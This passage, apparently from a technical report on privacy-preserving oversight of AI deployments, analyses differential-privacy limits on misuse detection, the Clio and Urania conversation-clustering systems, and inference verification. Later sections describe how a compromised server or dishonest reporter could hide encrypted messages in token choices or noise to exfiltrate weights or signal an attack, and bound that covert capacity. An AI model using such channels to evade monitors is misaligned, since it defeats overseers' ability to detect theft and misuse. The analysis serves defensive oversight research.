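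Under user-level privacy, D and D′ may differ in everything that one user did. If the host counts at most 20 conversations per user per day, one user can change the count by up to 20, so the noise needs a scale of 20/0.1, or 200. The alarm now sounds on 39% of normal days and 61% of abnormal ones, so it can't reliably detect a rise from a single day's count.

The program can avoid most of this loss by counting the users who had at least one flag. Each user can then change the result by only 1, so noise of scale 10 is enough again. This count also roughly doubles on an abnormal day if the extra flags come from many different users. However, the overseer can no longer notice a few people who misuse the system heavily, because someone with 20 harmful conversations adds no more to the count than someone with one.

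### What a year of daily counts costs

The privacy budget limits the total ε of all releases about the same records. How fast the daily counts use it depends on whether they protect individual conversations or users. A conversation takes place on one day and enters one count, so its ε is still 0.1 at the end of the year. A user who is active every day may affect all 365 counts.

Basic composition, the simplest rule, adds up the ε's for that user. The noise is independent from day to day, so the probabilities of the daily reports multiply, and so do the factors of e^0.1. Over a year, the total ε is 365 × 0.1, or 36.5. This allows a factor of e^36.5, about 7 quadrillion, so the guarantee provides almost no protection.

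Steinke shows that no better rule is possible if δ is zero. But the loss reaches the full 36.5 only if the noise falls on the same side of the true count every day of the year, which is extremely unlikely. Ignoring outcomes with a total probability of one in a million gives a much lower figure. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) states the standard rule of this kind, advanced composition, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan developed.

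*Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) gives a neater method for totaling privacy loss across reports. The privacy loss is the logarithm of how much likelier the published reports are with one set of records than with the other. Zero-concentrated differential privacy requires this loss to behave no worse than a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. A program with a given ε has a ρ of at most ε²/2, and the ρ values of successive reports add up. The host then converts the total back into ε.

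| Method | Total ε after k reports | One year (k = 365, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.000001) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | kε | 36.5 |
| Advanced composition | kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) | 13.9 |
| Zero-concentrated | ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), with ρ = kε²/2 | 11.9 |

Better accounting cannot reduce the total much further, because the exact worst case for programs with a given ε, which Kairouz and colleagues also derived, is a little over 10 here. The typical loss is smaller. By Bun and Steinke's method, ρ for the year is 1.8, so a typical year of counts would change the odds about a given user by a factor of about 6, whereas a loss of 11.9 would change them by a factor of about 150,000. A factor of 6 is still large given how small the daily budget looked.

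To keep a daily user's total privacy loss over the whole year to at most ε = 1, a host has to add far more noise. Normally distributed noise is the most convenient kind to use with Bun and Steinke's method. If each user changes each daily count by at most 1, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 102, which is large enough to hide a one-day rise of 100 in the count.

Weekly reporting uses the privacy budget far more efficiently. The program can count each user at most once a week and split the budget across 52 reports instead of 365, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise to about 39. If flags fall on users at random, about 690 users have at least one flag in a normal week and about 1,350 in an abnormal one. The overseer would almost certainly notice that difference, although it might learn of the misuse a week late.

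A budget is meaningless if it resets too often. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a system that allowed an ε of 16 per day, so within a few days the total was too large to give a meaningful guarantee. The paper argues that what the budget covers and how long the guarantee lasts matter more than the exact value of ε.

Sharing a budget among several overseers creates another leak. If a developer and a regulator both draw on it, the regulator can infer from a refusal that the developer has been asking questions, and possibly something about the answers. *Big Bird* (2025), a study of privacy budgets on the web, proves that such refusals can push the privacy loss to one party above that party's limit, by an amount that grows with the number of parties sharing the budget. Giving each overseer a fixed allowance would remove this signal, but the host would have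 to add the allowances together in case overseers pooled their answers.

### Testing for a change in the whole deployment

An overseer who only wants to know whether the day was normal often loses very little to privacy. Canonne, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses*, worked out how many records a private test needs to tell a distribution P from another, Q. Up to a constant factor, the number is

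1 / (ετ + (1 − τ)H²)

Here τ measures how much of the two distributions differs by more than a factor of e^ε. H² is the squared Hellinger distance, ½Σ(√P(x) − √Q(x))², between the distributions after trimming that excess. Without privacy, the number is one over the squared Hellinger distance between P and Q.

For flag rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the formula gives almost the same number of conversations at ε = 0.1 as with no privacy, and about nine times as many at ε = 0.01. The unit of protection in these calculations is a single conversation.

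The best private test for choosing between two explanations, P and Q, resembles the best ordinary one. For each record x, the ordinary test computes the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x), which measures how strongly the record favours P over Q, then adds up these values. The private test limits each value to a narrow range so that no single record has much influence, then adds noise to the sum and checks whether the result is above zero.

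Clamping hardly matters when the evidence is a small change in common behaviour, but it greatly increases the number of conversations needed when the evidence is a rare and unmistakable sign. Canonne and colleagues give formulas for both cases. Suppose a common behaviour falls from 52.5% of conversations to 47.5%. Leaving out constant factors, an ordinary test needs about 400 conversations and a private one with ε = 0.1 needs about 600. Now suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a phrase that never occurs on normal days. The ordinary test needs about 10,000 conversations and the private one 100,000. The ordinary test can stop at the first conversation containing the phrase, but the private test needs about ten of them because no single conversation may determine its result.

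The same method can estimate when misuse began. Canonne and colleagues prove that a private algorithm can usually locate the change to within about as many records as a private test needs to detect it. In the running example, the overseer could learn roughly when the change happened without identifying anyone involved.

### The limit on catching one person

To find one harmful user, the overseer needs an alarm that depends on what that user did. Fix a user and any rule for turning reports into an alarm about them, and let S be the set of reports that set it off. Let D be the records if the user behaved harmlessly and D′ the records if the same user did something harmful, with everybody else's unchanged. The false-positive rate is the probability that M(D) falls in S, and the detection rate is the probability that M(D′) does. User-level privacy covers exactly this pair, so

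detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

If the rule involves chance, the same inequality holds on average. The proof covers every possible rule, so no analysis of the reports can beat this limit. Kairouz and colleagues show that limits on the two error rates are equivalent to differential privacy, and *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) uses this equivalence to introduce the subject. The definition applies equally to a snoop who wants to know what an innocent person did and an overseer who wants to know whether someone is building a weapon, because both are trying to tell D from D′.

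Because misuse is rare, overseers have to keep false positives low, which makes the limit severe. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold from its scores on harmless activity alone. It cites earlier experiments in which people could review only 2% of cases. The table gives the highest possible detection rate at a 2% false-positive rate and at two lower rates, with δ at one in a million.

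| ε | 2% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 5.4% | 0.27% | 0.027% |
| 3 | 40% | 2.0% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 99% | 15% | 1.5% |
| ε needed for 90% detection | 3.8 | 6.8 | 9.1 |

(The 99% comes from a matching inequality, which puts the chance of a miss at no less than (1 − false-positive rate − δ)/e^ε.)

With 20,000 users, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means wrongly accusing 20 people a day. At ε = 1, that rate would give the overseer a 0.27% chance of catching the one person causing harm. If each day's reports had a fresh budget and the overseer judged them separately, an offender active every day would escape for about a year on average.

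The exact test that counts flags per user has a 99% detection rate and gives a false positive for a given harmless user on about one day in 100 million. Any private test that performed as well would need an ε of at least 18.4, so adding noise to the exact test cannot achieve a smaller ε without making it less accurate.

Combining reports over time makes persistent offenders easier to catch, but only because the total ε grows. After a year of daily counts at ε = 0.1, the bound on the total ε is 11.9, which no longer rules out reliable detection of someone who misused the system every day. By then, an innocent daily user has also lost the formal protection. Groups are easier to detect than individuals. If ε is 1 for each user, it is 10 for a group of ten accounts working together, and the inequality no longer rules out detecting them with few false alarms.

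### Making exceptions for offenders

The host could accept an ε of 7 and publish the figure, which would at least be honest. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* argues that in machine learning an accurate answer sometimes has to contain "the very signal that is meant to be private", and a high ε then reflects the task. The same applies here. But a high ε weakens privacy for every user. At ε = 7, an observer who starts with even odds about a yes-or-no fact could in principle guess right 99.9% of the time for any user.

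Kearns, Roth and colleagues remove the protection from offenders instead in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (2015), published in a journal as *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (2016). They consider an agency that searches a social network for a small number of targets, such as terrorists or people with an infectious disease. The agency can confirm that someone is a target only through a costly investigation, so it uses people's contacts to decide whom to investigate next. It acts only against confirmed targets, but those actions can still expose others. In an example from Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private*, you have a rare, stigmatised disease and have spoken to your small-town doctor and to your uncle, who specialises in the disease. If police arrest both men for fraud connected with the disease, your neighbours may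 work out that you are the link between them.

The search starts from a known target and investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of any targets among them, until it has investigated all the known targets' contacts. This part needs no noise. To find a new group, the algorithm scores each person not yet investigated on closeness to the known targets, adds Laplace noise to the scores, and investigates people in order of noisy score until it finds another target. It outputs only the list of confirmed targets. The privacy loss for ordinary people is (k − 1)ε when the search finds k separate groups, however many of them the agency investigates.

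Kearns and colleagues tested the search on a network of 235,710 film actors, with artificial targets and an ε of 0.05 for each new group. When most targets belonged to one large group, the private search did nearly as well as the noiseless search. It fell further behind when the targets formed several groups of similar size, and both searches did badly when all the groups were small. In all three settings, e^ε for ordinary people stayed below 2.

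The limit on detection does not apply to this scheme, because the scheme does not treat two sets of records as neighbours if a person is a target in one and not in the other. For the same reason, it does not protect information about whether someone is a target. It also assumes that investigations never go wrong and that the agency can already see everyone's contacts.

In a confined deployment, reviewers inside would have to investigate and release only the names of confirmed offenders. With the two classifiers from the earlier example, they would see about five harmless conversations a day. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of those, they would expose about 18 innocent people a year, and the privacy guarantee would not cover those people.

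Protecting only some records also allows what Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues (2017), in *One-sided Differential Privacy*, call the exclusion attack. In their example, a building's tracking system reports Bob's location to Alice unless he is in the smokers' lounge, so when it gives no answer, she knows he is there. Similarly, if a host reported all flagged conversations except those of government officials, an overseer who expected a report and didn't get one could guess that the user was an official.

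Under one-sided differential privacy, an overseer who doesn't receive a record can't tell for certain whether it is sensitive. *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021) describes a program that never releases a sensitive record and releases each of the others, unaltered, with probability 1 − e^(−ε). The program therefore withholds a sensitive record with probability 1 and any other record with probability e^(−ε), a ratio of e^ε. If the host classed confirmed misuse as non-sensitive, the overseer would receive exact reports of 63% of cases at ε = 1 and only 10% at ε = 0.1. The program would withhold the rest only to protect people whose records are sensitive. The guarantee assumes that the observer doesn't know how one person's record relates to the rest. An observer who knows that the records are either all sensitive or all non-sensitive can tell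 which is true from even a noisy count of the non-sensitive ones.

A host can also keep alarms outside the budget. It applies the budget, ε, to routine statistics and releases alarms, names and transcripts exactly, subject to a hard limit such as three transcripts a month. The overseer then gets full detection. The people named have no differential privacy, and others may lose some too, since an observer who knows that no other user reached three flags can tell from the daily alarm whether the remaining user did. The host can therefore truthfully claim an ε of 1 only for the statistics, and can state separately how many people's records it may release.

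Exact alarms with a hard limit seem the most practical of these arrangements for deployments where a single user could do serious harm. The noisy counts alone may be enough where the main worry is a general rise in misuse.

### How ε relates to leakage

A budget in ε also limits min-entropy leakage, the gain in an observer's chance of guessing a secret in one try. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, proved that if a person's record can take v equally likely values, a report with a given ε leaks at most

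log₂ (v·e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε)) bits

about that person. For a yes-or-no fact, this is 0.07 bits at ε = 0.1 and 0.55 bits at ε = 1, so the chance of guessing right rises from 50% to at most 52.5% or 73%. For one of 20 equally likely diagnoses, ε = 1 allows a rise from 5% to 12.5%. The chance can never grow by more than a factor of e^ε, which corresponds to 1.44ε bits.

For the whole database, the limit is this figure multiplied by the number of people. With 20,000 users, a yes-or-no fact about each and ε at 0.1, that is about 1,400 bits. Alvim and colleagues show that some program could reach that limit, but a count of users leaks at most 14.3 bits, with or without noise. Counting the possible reports therefore gives the tighter limit on the total, while ε gives the tighter limit for each person. An exact one-bit alarm leaks at most one bit but doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any finite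 ε, so a host that wants to protect individuals as well as limit the total needs both limits.

Differential privacy restricts only how reports depend on users' records. ε does not limit what a dishonest reporter can send about other secrets, and neither ε nor the count can make that reporter honest. A program that ignored users' records and sent out the model's weights, or a prearranged signal to begin an attack, would have an ε of zero, because changing a user's records would not change its output. Kearns and colleagues point out a harmless version of this loophole, in which an agency that investigated everybody would get a perfect score for protecting people's contacts because it would never use information about those contacts.

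A dishonest reporter can even exploit the noise by replacing it with an encrypted message, just as it could with randomly chosen sending times. Laplace noise of scale 10, rounded to whole numbers, has an entropy of about 5.8 bits, so a single daily count could identify one of the 20,000 users within three days. Adding more noise to protect users better also increases how much the reporter could signal, to 10.1 bits a day at a scale of 200.

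The host can prevent this by adding the noise itself after the reporter has committed to a count. The reporter can still send information by lying about the count, since a number from 0 to 999 can carry at least 4 bits through noise of scale 10. If the noise has a scale of 200, a dishonest host could also subtract 100 from the count on an abnormal day without arousing suspicion. The overseer cannot supply the noise either, because it could then subtract the noise and recover the exact count. The noise has to come from a source that neither the host nor the overseer can control or read, such as a sealed device that both inspected before the host installed it.

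## Experiments with private summaries of AI use

An overseer who relies on alarms and noisy counts has to decide beforehand what to look for, and so will miss kinds of misuse that nobody expected. To find such misuse, some AI companies have a model sort conversations into groups and describe each group in a sentence or two. Analysts can then notice new patterns without reading anyone's conversations, and a host could in principle send the same descriptions to an outside overseer.

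### How Clio worked

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described an early system of this kind, which they had built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It worked in four steps:

- A small, cheap model read each conversation and summarised one aspect of it, such as the task the user wanted done.
- Another program turned each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. A standard algorithm called k-means then grouped the embeddings into clusters.
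- A larger model read a sample of the summaries in each cluster, along with some from outside it for contrast, and wrote a title and a short description.
- The system arranged the clusters in a hierarchy, so that analysts could start from a broad topic and work down.

Clio used four safeguards to protect users' privacy. The models were instructed to leave private information out of both the summaries and the cluster descriptions. Clio discarded clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. Finally, a model audited the descriptions and removed any cluster that still contained private information.

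None of this provides a mathematical guarantee, and Tamkin and colleagues thought that differential privacy would be hard to apply to such detailed text. Limiting capacity would not help much either. They estimate that processing 100,000 conversations, a day's traffic in the running example, would produce 1,000 clusters and cost about $49. If each cluster description is 60 words long, the descriptions could carry 2.9 million bits a day, slightly more than the transcripts of every flagged conversation.

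Clio was accurate on common topics. Reviewers checked its summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% accurate. The researchers also had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of these under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about 18 harmful topics, partly because Claude tended to avoid writing such material, which made the test conversations worse. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the final clusters.

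### The misuse that Clio found

Anthropic's staff used Clio to find several groups of accounts that broke the company's rules. One network was producing spam to influence search engines. No single conversation broke a rule, so a classifier that judged conversations one at a time would have missed the network. Another group used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and a third was reselling access to Claude. Staff also used Clio to look for unexpected problems when Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, and before the 2024 US elections.

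To compare Clio with Anthropic's existing safety classifiers, the researchers had a model give every conversation a concern score from 1 to 5. They compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged, and the correlation was 0.71. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged people asking for help with their résumés, programmers asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage their characters could do.

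The researchers treated the concern scores as the truth in this comparison, although a model also produced them. In a check on 200 conversations, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings. A disagreement therefore shows where to look, but a person still has to read conversations to find out which system was right.

For safety work, Anthropic turned off two of the four safeguards, the minimum cluster sizes and the automated audit. It also let a small number of authorised staff trace clusters back to accounts and read flagged conversations. The spam and role-play clusters were large, so they might have met the minimum sizes, but staff could not have removed the accounts without tracing the clusters back to them. Clio's successes against misuse are therefore evidence of what a company can do with full access to its own data, but only weak evidence of what an outside overseer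 could do with the private version.

Even with full access, Clio was poor at detecting rare misuse. Tamkin and colleagues say that it would not identify a single case of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove that a harmful behaviour is absent. In the running example, the day's 10 harmful conversations would not form a separate cluster if clusters average 100 conversations. The algorithm would put them in the nearest clusters, and the descriptions would mostly reflect the harmless conversations there.

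### Outside researchers and outside attackers

Anthropic still uses Clio but renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to the original announcement, *Clio* (2024). Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The teams received cluster descriptions and counts but no conversations.

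Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing it and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. This resembles an oversight channel in which the host filters information before it leaves. The staff shared most of the clusters that showed misuse, but withheld details of how users had got around the company's safeguards. Withholding those details is sensible for data that will be published, but a safety overseer would probably want them more than anything else in the report.

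Anthropic also warns against using the clusters to estimate how common a harm is. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that about 10% of conversations cover several topics but go into only one. The instructions also encourage the model to describe harm clearly, so a cluster's title can sound worse than the typical conversation in it. Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring how common something is.

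It is disputed whether the informal safeguards are strong enough. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider could extract private medical facts about invented patients from a local copy of Clio. The automated audit flagged none of the 163 clusters that leaked. With Claude models, the share of patients exposed fell from 26% in a sample of about 1,000 conversations to 2% in a sample of 100,000.

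Anthropic had privacy researchers at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's data. They failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit left out attackers who can influence which conversations the system analyses. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, partly because each study takes a random sample from a very large amount of traffic. A confined deployment with 100,000 conversations a day has much less traffic, which makes the attack easier, and sampling offers no protection if the host analyses every conversation.

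### How Urania adds differential privacy

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, replaced these informal safeguards with differential privacy. Their system, built at Google, also begins by summarising each conversation and turning the summary into an embedding. After that it differs from Clio:

- A private version of k-means produces cluster centres with noise in their positions. Each conversation then joins the nearest centre.
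- The program adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a threshold.
- For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The program counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent.
- A model writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords alone.

The model that writes the descriptions never sees a conversation, so it cannot reveal anything about one beyond what the keywords contain. This is a better safeguard than an instruction to leave out private details, because it works even if the model ignores its instructions. It also reduces how much information the report can carry. With five keywords per cluster, there are about 2.5 billion possible sets, so a cluster's description can carry at most 31 bits about the conversations, compared with 2,880 bits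 for 60 words of free text. A host still has to make sure that the model that picks the keywords handles each conversation separately, since the proof depends on it.

In the privacy theorem, the total ε is the sum of the ε values for the clustering, the keyword counts and the cluster sizes. The ε for the keyword counts is added only once, however many clusters there are, because each conversation belongs to only one cluster. The theorem assumes the keyword list is given, but in the main tests the list also came from the private conversations. This added 1 to the total ε, which the table includes.

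| Clustering | Keyword counts | Cluster sizes | Keyword list | Total ε | Topics covered | Private summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 72.3% | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 46.1% | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 27.1% | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7.8% | 64% |
| No noise | | | | Unlimited | 90.7% | Not reported |

These totals are high. At an ε of 17, one conversation could make a report up to 24 million times as likely. Even at an ε of 5, an observer who starts out 50% certain of a fact in one conversation could in principle become 99.3% certain of it.

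Actual leakage may be far below these limits, but the evidence is thin. Liu and colleagues ran Urania 200 times on 100 invented conversations, with an ε of 21. In half of the runs, one conversation was about a sensitive medical matter. Given one run with that conversation and one without, a simple detector identified the run that included it 53% of the time, compared with 58% for a simplified version of Clio that had no formal protection. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference. The stronger attack by Annamalai and colleagues, one of whom also worked on Urania, shows a clearer difference between the two systems. When the attacker named a patient's disease, the answer was always right against Clio, but right only 15% to 51% of the time against Urania with an ε of 25, depending on the model. At an ε of 50, it was right 58% to 100% of the time.

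### Fewer topics but preferred summaries

In the main test, Liu and colleagues ran Urania and their simplified Clio on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of a million conversations with various chatbots. They measured how many of the topics in Clio's summaries also appeared in Urania's. Without noise, Urania covered 90.7% of them, so writing from keywords alone loses about one topic in eleven. With noise, coverage fell from 72.3% at the weakest privacy setting to 7.8% at the strongest, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300.

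Most of the damage seems to come from the clustering. Noise averages about one conversation in the cluster sizes and between one and five in the keyword counts, which hardly matters in a large cluster. But as the clustering budget shrinks, the algorithm produces fewer usable centres and puts some centres where there are no conversations. Between the two weakest settings, the number of clusters fell by only 11% but topic coverage fell by 36%, so the algorithm may be losing certain kinds of conversation, though the researchers could not tell which kinds.

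Yet when a language model compared the two systems' summaries of randomly chosen conversations, it preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time across all the privacy settings and keyword lists. The two results are compatible because topic coverage gives every topic the same weight, while a randomly chosen conversation usually comes from a common topic. If 8 topics out of 100 accounted for 70% of conversations, a system that described those 8 well and ignored the rest could win 70% of the comparisons with a coverage of 8%.

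Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's preference for broad, concise summaries may also have affected the result, and that people might be more bothered by the lost detail. For example, when one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Both systems scored poorly when a model rated their summaries separately, averaging below 1.4 out of 5.

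Another measure, the similarity between each private summary and the nearest non-private one, was highest at the strongest privacy setting. Like the preferences, it does not account for topics that Urania drops, because those topics have no private summary to compare.

### What this means for finding misuse

Misuse is usually one of the rare topics. At the running example's rate of one conversation in 10,000, a million conversations would include about 100 harmful ones. Even without privacy protection, Liu and colleagues aimed for an average cluster larger than that, at about 150 conversations. At the strongest privacy setting, Urania's summaries would probably give an overseer an accurate picture of ordinary use but omit the misuse.

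An overseer can avoid this loss under differential privacy if it already knows what kind of misuse to look for. A classifier can count those 100 conversations, and noise for an ε of 1 changes the count by only about one on average. Urania must discover that the group exists, which is harder. A host could therefore use most of its privacy budget to count known kinds of misuse and use private summaries mainly to look for large new patterns, such as a spam network with thousands of conversations.

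The fixed keyword list also makes it harder to discover new kinds of misuse. If none of the 200 words fits a new kind, the description will be about something else, as it was for the question about Russian. Updating the list from recent conversations would use more of the privacy budget. Liu and colleagues leave continuous operation as an open problem, because the system would have to update both the keywords and the clusters while keeping its privacy guarantee.

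Urania's privacy guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each user. For someone who has one conversation a day, daily runs at an ε of 5 would add up to a total ε of 1,825 over a year under basic composition. Because Urania treats conversations separately, it cannot link five suspicious ones to the same person, as an alarm about a single user would require.

Liu and colleagues mention detecting safety policy violations as a reason to build such a system, but they did not test whether Urania could detect them. One way to test this would be to mix harmful conversations, in groups of different sizes, into a collection of ordinary ones and find the smallest group that still gets a recognisable description at each ε.

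### Urania on Gemini conversations

Google has since used Urania on its own users' data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million conversations in which people asked the Gemini chatbot to create or edit images. It reports about 800 clusters and the answers to 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user wanted to change the lighting. The total ε was at most 0.04 per conversation, less than a hundredth of the ε at the strongest setting in the 2025 tests.

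The size of the data helps, because each cluster contains about 2,500 conversations on average and can absorb more noise. Random sampling helps too. If each conversation has a probability q of entering the sample, and nobody outside knows which ones did, an analysis with a given ε has an effective ε of

ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

With a 1% sample, an analysis with an ε of 1.6 has an effective ε of 0.039. Tucker-Ray and colleagues report that they sampled at random and that their data are a small fraction of all use. They publish the total ε but not the sampling rate or the ε of each step.

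They were interested in popular uses and left out clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. They also could not check the classifications against the conversations, so they treat the results as a rough guide to which uses are more common. Their paper cites two newer differentially private systems for the same task, SHIP and CALLIOPE, both from October 2026. CALLIOPE works without embeddings, so it may avoid the clustering step in which Urania lost so many topics.

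Sampling is much less useful to an overseer who is looking for rare misuse. A 1% sample of the running example's traffic is 1,000 conversations a day and would include one of the 10 harmful ones only about once every ten days.

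## Experiments with re-running a model to check its answers

Language models choose their words partly at random. A compromised program could instead choose them to encode an encrypted message, and the text would look just as natural. It could do this in answers to users and in any report a model writes for an overseer. Inference verification removes most of this freedom to choose words. The host records the source of the random choices behind each answer, re-runs the model with the same input and random choices, and checks that the recorded answer is what the model would have written.

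Rinberg and colleagues designed their version to stop a thief who controls the server that runs the model and has an accomplice among its users. It works in three steps:

- A gateway between the server and the users logs every prompt and answer, along with a random seed and the versions of the model and code.
- A separate, trusted verification server re-runs a random sample of the logged requests.
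- Security staff investigate answers that contain tokens the model would not have produced. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time.)

### How a seed fixes the answer

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which is higher for likelier tokens. Many serving programs then use the Gumbel-max method to pick one. They draw a random number g for each token i from a fixed distribution and output the token with the largest total

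ℓ_i + T·g_i

where ℓ_i is the token's logit and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the text is. This picks each token with the probability that the model assigns to it. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from the seed, so a second run with the same seed and the same logits picks the same token.

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "boat" and 1.5 for "ship", the temperature is 1, and the seed produces the numbers 0.3 and 0.9. Adding these to the logits gives 2.3 and 2.4, so the model writes "ship". A thief could make the server write "boat" instead as a signal, and nobody who saw only the text would notice. The verifier has the seed, so it can work out that the total for "boat" was 0.1 lower than the total for "ship".

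The verifier runs the prompt and the recorded answer through the model together, which gives the logits at every position in one pass. This is 3 to 10 times as fast as generating the answer. If the verifier generated the answer again instead, a single different token would change everything after it.

### Why honest runs still differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when added from left to right, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In a language model, the order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. *Vosti* (2026) lists further causes, such as how the server divides up long prompts and whether it reuses earlier results. Mixture-of-experts models, which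 send each token through only a few of their components, may be more sensitive, because a small error can change which components handle a token.

Rounding errors change the choice of token only when the highest totals are nearly tied. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98% of tokens matched between honest runs with the same seed, and that where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three candidates. The match is closer on a lightly loaded machine. Rinberg and colleagues asked OpenAI's 4o-mini model for 1,000 answers to one prompt, all with the same seed. The answers diverged at about 5% of the points where they could have, compared with 0.2% for a small Llama model on the researchers' own equipment.

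### The accepted-token bound

The verifier has to accept any token that rounding errors could plausibly explain. For each token i at position t, Rinberg and colleagues estimate the probability L_t(i) that an honest run with this seed would have produced it. The verifier accepts the tokens whose probability reaches a threshold τ:

A_t = {i : L_t(i) ≥ τ}

A thief who wants to avoid detection has to choose every token from these sets. If the sets for an answer of n tokens have sizes |A₁|, |A₂| and so on, the number of acceptable answers is the product of the sizes. A choice among M answers can carry at most log₂ M bits, so

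hidden bits ≤ log₂ (|A₁| · |A₂| · … · |Aₙ|) = Σ log₂ |A_t|

This limit holds for every code the thief might use, as does the limit on reports with a fixed number of possible values. Positions with only one accepted token add nothing to this limit.

If 2% of positions accept two tokens and the rest accept one, the limit is 0.02 × log₂ 2, or 0.02 bits per token. A 500-token answer could then hide 10 bits. Rinberg and colleagues offer the 2% as a simplified description of their results. They prove a bound of about this size under several further assumptions:

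- Positions with two accepted tokens occur independently of one another, and the thief cannot make them more common through the choice of prompt.
- The accomplice does not know the seed, and the seed is too long to send within the answer.
- The random numbers for each token depend on all the tokens before it.
- The server has time to try only a limited number of alternative answers.

The limit on searching matters because each choice leads to a different continuation, and some continuations offer more choices than others. If the accomplice knew the seed and the server could search without limit, there would be, on average, about 1.02^500, or 20,000, acceptable 500-token answers. Choosing among them would convey 14.3 bits instead of 10, just enough to identify one of the 20,000 users in the running example.

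A stricter design makes the server commit to each token before it receives the random numbers for the next. This should reduce the leak further, but Rinberg and colleagues' formula for it gives 0.86 bits per token with the same figures, far more than the bound for the looser design. The formula appears to be mistaken, because it treats a token the thief cannot control as always wrong, although with two possible symbols it would be right half the time by chance. Correcting this gives about 0.0003 bits per token.

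### What the test found

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Each model wrote replies of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers counted how many tokens the verifier would have accepted at each position, which sets an upper limit on how much information any attack could leak through those answers. They did not build an attack.

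The probability estimates were imperfect, and about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens from Qwen3-30B, the largest model, received the worst possible score. The researchers therefore added a check on each token's rank by logit, before the random numbers are applied. A low-scoring token is "suspicious" if it ranks near the top (within the first eight in the main results) and "dangerous" if it ranks lower. In honest text, only dangerous tokens count as false positives.

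With this rule, a thief could hide less than 0.5% of the maximum information in Qwen3-30B's answers. A token chosen freely from the whole vocabulary carries about 16 bits, so the limit is about 0.08 bits per token, four times the simplified estimate. Stealing the weights would take at least 200 times as long. For a 1-terabyte model whose servers send out 1 terabyte of text a day, the time would rise from about one day to more than 200 days. If the thief could first compress the weights 16 to 100 times, as Brown and colleagues estimate, the time would fall to between 2 and 12 days. A cap on total outbound data would slow the theft further. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to compress answers, which would allow tighter caps.

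The factor of 200 is relative to a thief who can send any token, which would produce obvious gibberish. A more careful thief might hide one bit per token by choosing between the two likeliest tokens. A limit of 0.08 bits per token would slow that thief only twelvefold.

The 0.5% figure also depends on how the host treats suspicious tokens. Each can carry up to 3 bits, because the thief has eight ranks to choose from. In the main results, fewer than 0.5% of honest tokens were suspicious, so they added at most 0.015 bits per token to the average. But if a thief sent only suspicious tokens, the average could reach 3 bits per token. The host therefore has to limit how many suspicious tokens it tolerates, as well as look for dangerous ones.

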